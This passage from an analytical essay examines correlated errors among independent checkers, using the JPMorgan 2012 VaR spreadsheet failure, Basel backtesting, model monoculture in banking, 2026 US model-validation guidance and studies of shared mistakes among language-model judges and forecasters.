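Almeida and colleagues looked for a more radical difference, by pairing AI-written programs with ones that people had written years before such models existed. A pair counted as failing only if both programs failed. For one of three small problems, they compared groups of programs that each failed on an average of 1 input in 100,000:

| Pair | Reduction in failure rate compared with one program |
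|---|---|
| Two AI-written programs | 119 times |
| Two human-written programs | 212 times |
| One of each | 407 times |
| Any pair, if failures were independent | 100,000 times |

On another problem, some groups of mixed pairs failed together less often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative correlation was possible. Almeida and colleagues warn that estimates at such low failure rates can depend on a single remaining type of fault. Still, the mixed pairs did best in almost all their comparisons. A fully automated economy would have to find that kind of difference among machines, because people would no longer write one of the programs in each pair.

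### Checkers without a gold program

For AI checkers, the input x is a fault in a risk estimate, and d(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses it. Checkers bought from separate companies have separate authors, but so did the 27 students' programs. Whether the checkers also miss different faults has to be measured.

Knight and Leveson could measure this because they had a gold program to supply the right answers. An insurer could do something similar by planting known errors in estimates and counting how often its checkers miss the same ones. The result would hold only for the kinds of error that someone had thought to plant, and very low rates would take too many planted errors to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable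 software. Under the rule of three, the insurer would need about three million planted errors with no joint misses to support a claim that two checkers miss the same error less than once in a million.

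## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and the review that passed it

A bank that replaces a risk model can run the old and new models side by side and investigate why their results differ, even though it has no gold program to supply the right answer. JPMorgan Chase replaced a risk model in January 2012, and its reviewers approved the new one without making that comparison. The portfolio in this case lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

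The model calculated *value at risk* (VaR), the loss a portfolio is expected to exceed on only a stated share of days. If a portfolio's 95% one-day VaR is $66 million, the bank expects to lose more than $66 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how much more the bank could lose on such a day.

Two investigations reconstructed the events. The bank's management task force reported in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March. The title refers to a London trader whose positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

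### The new model halves the reported risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In the first quarter of 2012, its traders tripled the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion.

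In January the growing portfolio pushed both the CIO and the bank as a whole over their VaR limits. The bank temporarily raised its overall limit from $125 million to $140 million while the CIO waited for approval of a new model. When the new model came into use late that month, the CIO's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million. The positions had not changed, but the CIO was back under its limit and its traders could buy more without exceeding it.

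The old model may have been too cautious, so a lower figure was not suspicious in itself. CIO analysts had concluded that the old model was too cautious, according to the Senate report passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). But the same passage describes CIO traders, risk staff and analysts who often attacked the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the results, which means they were looking only for errors that overstated risk.

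### What the reviewers tested and accepted

The new model's developer worked for the CIO in London, had never built a VaR model before, and reported to an executive who oversaw the portfolio's trading. The bank's Model Review Group, a separate unit, had to audit and approve the model.

The reviewers compared the model's VaR with the portfolio's actual daily profits and losses, but only for some of the days in a two-month period. Each day's VaR required position data for the previous 264 trading days, and the reviewers accepted the developer's statement that the CIO did not have enough data for a longer test. They also decided not to compare the new model's results with the old model's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated, so its VaR should be more accurate.

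The reviewers noticed that CIO staff calculated the figure by copying data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, a process they considered "error prone", according to CFO. They approved the model anyway and asked the CIO to automate the process, but the CIO never did. PFI's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that nobody had properly checked the spreadsheet formulas and that some manual inputs were out of date.

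The CIO was breaching its limits, so it wanted the model quickly. The task force found some evidence that this pressure hurried the reviewers and may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws. Controls inside the CIO were also weak. According to CFO's account of the task force report, the risk committee seldom met, the chief risk officer was still learning the job, and risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders.

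### The error in the spreadsheet

To estimate volatility, the model measured how much certain market quantities changed from day to day. One was the hazard rate, the rate of default that market prices imply. The developer meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

intended: (new − old) / ((new + old) / 2)

spreadsheet: (new − old) / (new + old)

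The sum is twice the average, so every relative change was half its proper size. If a hazard rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula would give a change of 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 4.8%. Halving every change also halves the measured volatility.

Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), following the task force report, attributes part of the loss to this error. The task force did not conclude that the error also explains why VaR fell by half. It could not tell whether the error affected every instrument, and changes in correlation would have offset some of the effect. The new method was also supposed to give a lower figure than the old one.

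The data also understated the volatility of many contracts, which traded so rarely that their recorded prices stayed the same for days. CIO staff tried to estimate the missing price changes from contracts that traded more often, but did so inconsistently.

In April the bank told investors that the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million. On May 10 it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. It found the division error only after it had abandoned the new model.

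### Where a second calculation would have caught it

The best opportunity to catch the error came after the reviewers had approved the formula on paper and before the CIO used the spreadsheet. A second programmer could have rewritten the calculation from the model's documentation and run it on the same prices. For any hazard rate that the error affected, the two programs would have disagreed by exactly a factor of two. The comparison would have missed the error only if the second programmer had also divided by a sum instead of an average, which is a clerical mistake rather than one caused by a hard problem.

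Comparing the two models' totals would have taken less work, because the bank already had both numbers, but it might not have been enough. The reviewers expected the new VaR to be lower, and a drop from $132 million to $66 million fit that expectation. They would also have had to work out how much each change in method contributed to the drop, then look for any part of it that those changes didn't explain.

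Recalculation would not have fixed the stale prices. A second program that read the same prices would have shown the same low volatility for those contracts, and the agreement between the programs would have been misleading. The checker needed prices from another source to find the fault.

Another of the bank's models put the portfolio's possible loss at $6.3 billion, but a senior CIO risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", as Insider Monkey's *A 3,000 Word, 48-Point Analysis Of The Whale Trade Investigation* recounts from the Senate report. The figure came from the Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates a loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand. A loss of about that size in the first year suggests that this model also underestimated the risk, though by much less than the VaR model did. Insider Monkey therefore gives the model too much credit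 in saying that it "proved correct". The estimate should still have prompted questions, but the risk manager had the power to reject it without answering any.

A correct VaR would have given one more warning, but it might not have stopped the traders, because managers were already disregarding other warnings. By February the portfolio had far exceeded another type of risk limit, and Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, agreed to raise it, calling it "old and outdated". An internal notice in mid-April recorded a breach of 1,074% that had lasted 71 days. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the CIO's judgement, execution and escalation in the first quarter as poor.

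Drew described one day's loss as an eight-standard-deviation event. PFI points out that, under the usual bell curve, such a loss should happen once in several trillion years. If the estimated standard deviation was half what it should have been, the loss was a four-standard-deviation event, which the bell curve would produce about once in 125 years. Underestimating volatility by half can therefore make a rare loss look tens of billions of times less likely. Even once in 125 years seems too rare here, which suggests that the bell curve was wrong too.

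### How supervisors check VaR against outcomes

Bank supervisors' standard method for checking VaR against outcomes is *backtesting*. Under a rule from the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, a bank compares its 99% one-day VaR with its actual results over 250 trading days, about a year. An *exceedance* is a day when the loss is larger than the VaR. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceedances on average over that period. Up to four exceedances put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

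The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against losses. Under the original 1996 rule, supervisors multiplied VaR by 3 for a model in the green zone and by 4 for one in the red zone, with steps in between. An underestimate therefore costs the bank money only if the test detects it.

Suppose that losses exceed the VaR with probability p each day, independently of other days. The chance that the model lands in the green zone is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of

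C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The bank states that p is 1%. If it is really 2%, the model still has a 44% chance of a green result:

| True exceedance rate | Expected exceedances | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (as stated) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A stricter threshold would fail too many good models. If the green zone stopped at two exceedances, a model with a true exceedance rate of 2% would pass only 12% of the time, but an accurate model would fail 46% of the time. More data would help, since with 1,000 days and a limit of 14 exceedances, the 2% model would pass about 10% of the time and an accurate one about 92%. But collecting that much data takes four years, and a portfolio that can triple in a quarter will not stay the same for that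 long.

Backtesting is much better at finding large errors. If losses follow a bell curve and a 99% VaR is half as large as it should be, exceedances will occur on about 12% of days, or roughly 30 times a year. On average, the fifth exceedance, which ends a green result, would come after about 40 trading days, and the tenth after about 80. JPMorgan used its new model for about 70 trading days. Even a test that works well can take longer to detect an error than traders take to build a dangerous position.

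The rule also counts exceedances without regard to size, so a loss $1 million above the VaR counts the same as one $300 million above it. The percentages in the table assume that days are independent, but large losses tend to cluster when markets are turbulent. A model tested in a calm year may pass easily and then have many exceedances in a single month.

A backtest also needs accurate profit and loss figures. In this case, the figures came partly from the CIO traders whose risk the bank was trying to measure. The traders hid losses by valuing their positions too favourably, and in July 2012 the bank restated its first-quarter results to recognise another $660 million of losses. A backtest that used the original figures would have compared a faulty VaR with misstated profits.

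Estimates of daily trading losses are still among the easiest risk estimates to check. The VaR threshold is low enough that, if the model is accurate, losses exceed it two or three times a year, whereas the insurer with 100 warehouses may wait ten years for a fire.

### When every bank passes and the system is fragile

Backtesting examines one bank at a time. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019) argue in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that this can miss a danger that arises from similarity between banks. They call it *risk monoculture*, by analogy with a field where every plant is vulnerable to the same disease. Institutions that use similar models underestimate the same risks and then react to bad news in the same way.

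Suppose ten banks own the same bond and each has a 99% VaR limit of $100 million. In a calm market the bond's VaR is 1% of its value, so each bank can hold $10 billion. Their models are accurate for that market, and all ten pass the Basel test. Then a shock raises the VaR to 2%. Each bank must now cut its holding to $5 billion, so together they try to sell $50 billion of the bond at once. The price falls, measured volatility rises again, and the limits force more sales.

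One bank could probably have sold its $5 billion without much trouble. The danger comes from what the banks do together, which none of their models includes. Daníelsson and colleagues call this *endogenous risk* because market participants create it through their own behaviour. *Exogenous risk*, such as an asteroid strike, comes from outside the system. They argue that nearly all risk models treat risk as exogenous, which is usually harmless for a small institution in a normal market, but not when everyone has to sell.

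Models that learn from past prices make the cycle worse, because their risk estimates are low after quiet years and high after a crisis. Banks therefore take on the most risk when conditions look safest. Supervisors cannot easily learn from outcomes, because the typical OECD country has one financial crisis every 43 years.

Using different models would reduce the danger. If five of the ten banks estimated VaR from decades of data, the shock would barely change their estimates, and they could hold their bonds or even buy more from the others. But those banks would be slower to notice a lasting increase in risk.

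Daníelsson and colleagues warn that forcing banks' risk models to agree makes the financial system more fragile. Supervisors may want every model to give the same risk for a test portfolio, because large differences suggest that some of the models are wrong. But a bank whose model disagrees with the others then has an incentive to change it, even if it was the only one that was right. Comparing models is useful for finding mistakes like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet, but a checker should ask why models differ before requiring them to agree.

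Daníelsson and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the trend, because banks will choose the best available method and the best methods will resemble one another. They also expect banks' AI systems to deal directly with supervisors' AI systems. An earlier version of the paper, *Artificial intelligence, financial risk management and systemic risk* (2017), predicts that this would make compliance very efficient, since both sides would represent knowledge in similar ways. In an audit, that similarity also leads to shared errors, because if neither system can represent a certain risk, the supervisor's system will approve the bank's estimate.

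The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how similar banks' models are. Its own example of the Swiss franc's jump in January 2015 suggests they may not be very similar, because the most commonly used risk models had given vastly different probabilities for such a large move. But even when models' estimates differ in level, they can all rise on the same day, which is enough to set off simultaneous sales.

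The paper also claims that people can't ask an AI how it would respond to a hypothetical crisis, the way they could ask a human policymaker. That claim is out of date. People now routinely ask language models such questions, although the answers may not predict what the models would do. The case against monoculture does not depend on this claim.

### US guidance on model validation in late 2026

In April 2011, about nine months before JPMorgan's review, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model validation. The guidance became known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, and remained the main US text on the subject for fifteen years.

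On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the guidance that describes outcomes analysis, benchmarking and effective challenge. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

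Under SR 26-2, banks should have their models independently challenged but can decide how to organise this. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank's risk department is structured. JPMorgan's case gives this view some support, because having a separate review group did not prevent the failure. The guidance allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, if it gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. JPMorgan's CIO could have claimed an urgent need in January 2012, when it was over its VaR limit.

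The guidance excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model. JPMorgan's VaR calculation would probably qualify as a model because it applied statistical theory to market data, even though the fault lay in one line of arithmetic. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

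SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, so if a bank asks a language-model agent to validate its VaR model, the guidance covers the VaR model but not the agent. It also describes effective challenge as the work of "individuals" and does not discuss whether an AI system could do that work. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out such questions themselves. The agencies have said they plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

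The OCC has since gone further on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4, which announces a framework that examiners can use to assess AI at banks. "Super intelligence" here is a new official name for AI, taken from a recent executive order, and does not mean a system smarter than people. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and lists risk management among their uses, so examiners could apply it to an AI validator. The OCC prepared the text with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

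Under the framework, uses with more serious consequences may call for more independent validation and closer human oversight. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may also adapt the independence of its checks to how quickly the system changes and how much it relies on outside suppliers. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. Neither the framework nor SR 26-2 therefore obliges a bank to show that an AI validator catches the validated model's errors.

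If an AI system produces a VaR figure each day, a supervisor can count exceedances without knowing how the system works. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) published an argument that standard validation techniques cannot be applied to AI models at all, and that banks should rely on separate performance tests, or "evals". That is too sweeping for risk estimates. An AI checker whose output is a written approval is harder to validate, because the bank has no exceedances to count and would have to plant errors instead.

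## Measured shared errors among language models used as checkers

Finding out what an AI checker misses requires testing it on cases with known answers. Since 2025, several research groups have used benchmark questions, which have known answers, to measure how often language models make the same mistakes.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer became the panel's verdict. The 1,000 sentence pairs came from the MNLI data set. A hundred people had judged each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 items each from SNLI, which poses the same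 task, and AlphaNLI, which offers only two possible answers.

On MNLI, the nine models got between 28% and 36% of the items wrong. The error correlation between two models averaged 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Panels of five had an effective number of 1.96 on average, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6.

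To measure how much shared errors reduce accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, at the same rates, but voted independently. On MNLI, the simulated panel got 94% of items right, 22 points more than the real panel.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
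| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy if votes were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On SNLI and AlphaNLI, the best single judge beat the panel it belonged to. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

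Kohli's nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time, or wrong about once in eleven. If the judges were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong only about once in 5,000 cases. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) recommends treating unanimous agreement among AI agents as a possible warning sign, especially in new or ambiguous situations. That makes sense where there is reason to suspect a shared blind spot, but it would be a poor general rule, because Kohli's judges were still more reliable when they were unanimous. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

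A model's agreement with itself is weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered the same question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of questions, and 48% of those confident answers were wrong. A smaller check found that some GPT and Claude models shared more confident mistakes than chance would explain.

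Kohli also tested other ways of combining the nine votes. One method estimated each judge's reliability from how the judges agreed with one another, and another gave more weight to judges with better records. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on another data set but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. No set of weights can produce the right answer when all nine judges give the same wrong one.

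Telling the models to reason step by step made the results slightly worse. The correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Whether two models had the same maker was a weak guide to their independence. The correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different makers and had a correlation of 0.603.

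Kohli estimates that ten human answers are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the data set. People therefore seem to do better than the models, but the comparison favours them because the most common human answer counts as correct by definition. On a question with two possible answers, more than half of the people can never be wrong, although all nine models can be. Kohli also drew the answers at random from the 100 given for each item, rather than following particular people across items. The estimate is weak evidence about whether human auditors of a fire estimate would share fewer mistakes than AI ones.

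### False agreement and the contradiction test

An insurer usually has no answer key, so Gorbett and colleagues asked how much shared error can be detected without one. They used 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Two models judged the same claims, and the researchers called it *false agreement* when both accepted a false one.

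The test uses pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each model judges the two claims separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing any arithmetic. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, and the contradiction test shows that it is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so they can't be told apart from correct ones without the answer key.

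The insurer could run this test by asking its checkers, on separate occasions, whether the chance of a fire is above 1 in 1,000 and whether it is below. That would expose a checker that tends to approve whatever it reads, but not two checkers that both rely on a database with no fires in automated buildings, because both would consistently answer that the chance is below 1 in 1,000. The test becomes less useful as checkers improve, because more consistent checkers make fewer of the mistakes it can find. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements in the models' text answers, depending on the data set.

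On three of the four data sets used for this test, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The contradiction test alone could prove only that 2% to 11% were false. On the fourth data set, which contains simple factual statements, less than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false.

These percentages would be lower where most claims are true, because half of the claims in the test are false by design. If two checkers both accept the same 80% of true claims and the same 10% of false ones, then 11% of the claims they both accept are false. If only one claim in twenty were false, that share would drop to 0.7%. An insurer whose estimates are mostly sound would see few false agreements, though each could be expensive.

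### Why mixing model families helped so little

Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

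The joint-miss formula explains this, because a lower correlation doesn't reduce its first term, p₁p₂, which made up about half of all false agreement in these data. The fairest comparison covers only the three families with more than one model, because the two remaining models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. In that comparison, mixing families lowered the correlation by about a fifth with the first type of probe. Since the correlation term accounted for only the other half of false agreement, the total should fall by about a tenth, which is close to the observed reduction.

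False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between pairs of models, so a particular pair could do much better or worse than average. An insurer would learn more by testing the two checkers it plans to use than by finding out whether different companies made them. It could also send the jointly accepted claims with the lowest confidence to another reviewer. When the researchers ranked jointly accepted claims by the probes' confidence, 23% of the lowest tenth were false, compared with 10% of a random selection.

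### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on HELM, a benchmark collection from Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. Random picks among the wrong answers would match 33% and 13% of the time. Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, a point that *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes about this kind of measure.

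Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but on HELM, accuracy had a larger effect. A pair's agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher for a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy, compared with about 2 points higher if both models came from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are usually right. The researchers therefore computed

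similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. The researchers divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. On both benchmarks they used, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

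This similarity also affects how models grade one another. In Kim and colleagues' data, a judge counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own, so it marked right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. As a result, all the judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. When Goel and colleagues had judges grade free-text answers, the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. This is a broader version of models' preference for their own family's work. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links shared failures to judges that approve too much, including among models with no common lineage.

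Kim, Goel and their colleagues studied models that are now well over a year old, but evidence from 2026 shows that errors are still strongly correlated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models that were current in June, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. These figures are similar to Kohli's, but the tasks differ, so they don't show whether the correlation is still rising.

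Two other papers looked for a trend in answers instead of errors. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models and found that newer releases gave more conventional answers, but the effect mostly disappeared when small models and flagships were compared separately. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found rising agreement over two years but calls the result only suggestive, and several models that one company released within a few months showed no rise. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found an exception to the general similarity. Deviations by Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, although models from the same two companies were Kohli's most correlated pair. A low correlation on one task is therefore weak evidence of independence on another.

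### How correlation can rise while joint misses fall

The trend may arise because AI systems, as they become more capable, lose their individual errors faster than the errors they all share. *Three Ceilings* (2026) builds an economic model on this assumption but doesn't measure whether it holds.

Suppose that 2% of faults are invisible to every checker, and that checkers miss the remaining faults independently. Better technology then reduces the chance of missing one of those remaining faults from 10% to 1%:

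| | Older checkers | Newer checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that one checker misses | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Error correlation | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Faults that both checkers miss | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches | 75% | 33% |

Fewer faults get past the two checkers even though the correlation between their errors more than quadruples, so more similar errors do not by themselves make an audit worse. But they make the second checker less useful, and adding more checkers of this kind cannot bring the share of faults they all miss below 2%.

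Chen looked for such a floor by counting the questions that every model got wrong. In a larger pool of 67 models, including GPT-5.5, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proves that two groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models fail together. An insurer with many checkers therefore has to count joint failures directly.

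The 5.2% may be too high. The best single model scored only 84% on these problems, and an automatic grader that rejects a correct answer because of its format can mark every model wrong at once. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports this kind of mistake. Its panel of four models from different families was marked unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 GPQA questions, but the panel was right on two of those six. On another, all four models reported a quantity of energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A shared convention like this could plausibly lead several checkers to misread a risk estimate in the same way.

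The two papers also count different things. In the jury's six cases, the models agreed on an answer, while Chen counts a question as a joint failure even if all the wrong answers differ. A checker that recomputes a wrong fire probability and gets a different wrong number still raises an alarm.

### Multiple-choice questions and risk estimates

Kohli, Kim, Goel and Gorbett all relied mostly on short tasks with a few possible answers. Chen tested whether the format matters by asking the same 79 GPQA questions in two ways. With multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed the same 10 questions, or 12.7%. A list of options gives a model a chance to guess right, and with dozens of models at least one usually will.

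Multiple-choice results may understate how often all checkers fail on a risk estimate, because a risk estimate comes without a list of options. The closest evidence is from probability forecasts, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models. Neither kind of test involves a long audit in which a checker can search for data, run calculations and ask questions. Error correlations in such audits could be higher or lower.

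### How much difficulty explains

Models may err together because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) re-examined results from HELM and Hugging Face with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the apparent excess correlation then disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. Kohli, however, had found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one, or about 14% with a finer scale. Goel and colleagues also concluded that difficulty explained little.

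The disagreement is partly about what counts as difficulty. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* estimates it from the models' own results, so a question that all models fail because of a shared gap in their training data also counts as difficult. Difficulty in this sense is the function d(x) from Eckhardt and Lee's theory of separately written programs, which describes a pattern of failures but not its cause.

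When every checker misses a fault, the insurer's losses are the same whether the cause is a gap in the models' training data or evidence too thin for any system to find the fault. The remedy depends on the cause. A model trained on other data might catch a fault missed because of a training gap, but if the current evidence is too thin, the insurer needs better evidence.

Some of the shared errors in Kohli's data may not be errors. On 22 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, fewer than half of the 100 people supported the "correct" answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

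### When a different checker is worth having

Using a different model as a checker helps little if that model is inaccurate. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models and had each group vote by majority. On the harder benchmark, the majority was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

Diversity did help when the models were about equally good. Chen compared a mixed group of such models with repeated answers from the best model. The mixed group had an error correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 for the repeated answers, and was on average 2.7 points more accurate. The advantage appeared in all 60 ways Chen tried of splitting the data, but it was smaller and not statistically significant on mathematics problems.

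These results concern majority votes. A weak checker can't outvote a strong one if a single objection is enough to hold back a price.

In theory, training checkers on different data could reduce shared errors more than using different brands. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies models that all learn from one data set. If one fire record in 10,000 comes from an automated building, a data set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no such record. Every checker trained on a set without one may make the same mistake. The chance that three separate data sets of that size all lack one is only 5%.

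A pooled set of 30,000 records has the same 5% chance of lacking one, so the benefit here comes from having more records rather than from keeping them in separate sets. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case more data is the only remedy, because no training method can recover information that is missing from the data. Training several models on the same data can still reduce errors caused by random choices during training.

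A checker can also gather its own evidence by running tests. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) studies ways to choose among AI-written programs in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Tests that never trigger a fault miss it every time. A model that reasons about the code makes less predictable mistakes, so the two methods can correct each other. But when the model was given the test results before judging the code, it relied on them too much and became less accurate. An insurer could apply this by having a checker record its own fire estimate before receiving the original, unlike Roy and Singh's critic, which reads the draft first.

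Checkers that write their own tests may also err by rejecting correct work. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates tests for the work of AI agents. On 33 tasks, its tests rejected 97% of submissions that did nothing and 89% of those that had been cut short or corrupted, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which were correct. An insurer that used such a checker would let few bad prices through, but it would need another way to tell which of the many rejected prices were sound.

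## AI forecasters that misjudge the same probabilities

A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, but a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. Researchers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores

(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens

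(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only if p equals q, so the expected penalty is lowest when they are equal. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would minimize the expected penalty by reporting 100%.

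Forecasts should also be *calibrated*. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone is not enough, because an estimator that gives every warehouse the average fire rate is calibrated but can't tell a safe building from a dangerous one.

For rare harms, a wrong estimate can score better than the correct one for years, even under a proper scoring rule. In a year without a fire, the insurer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 scores slightly better than the true chance of 1 in 1,000, because it is closer to zero. The correct estimate scores better only on average over many years.

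### Three models on 568 questions

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, all of which had already resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received each question's title and background but not its outcome. Spiro compared their scores with the score of the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

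| | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
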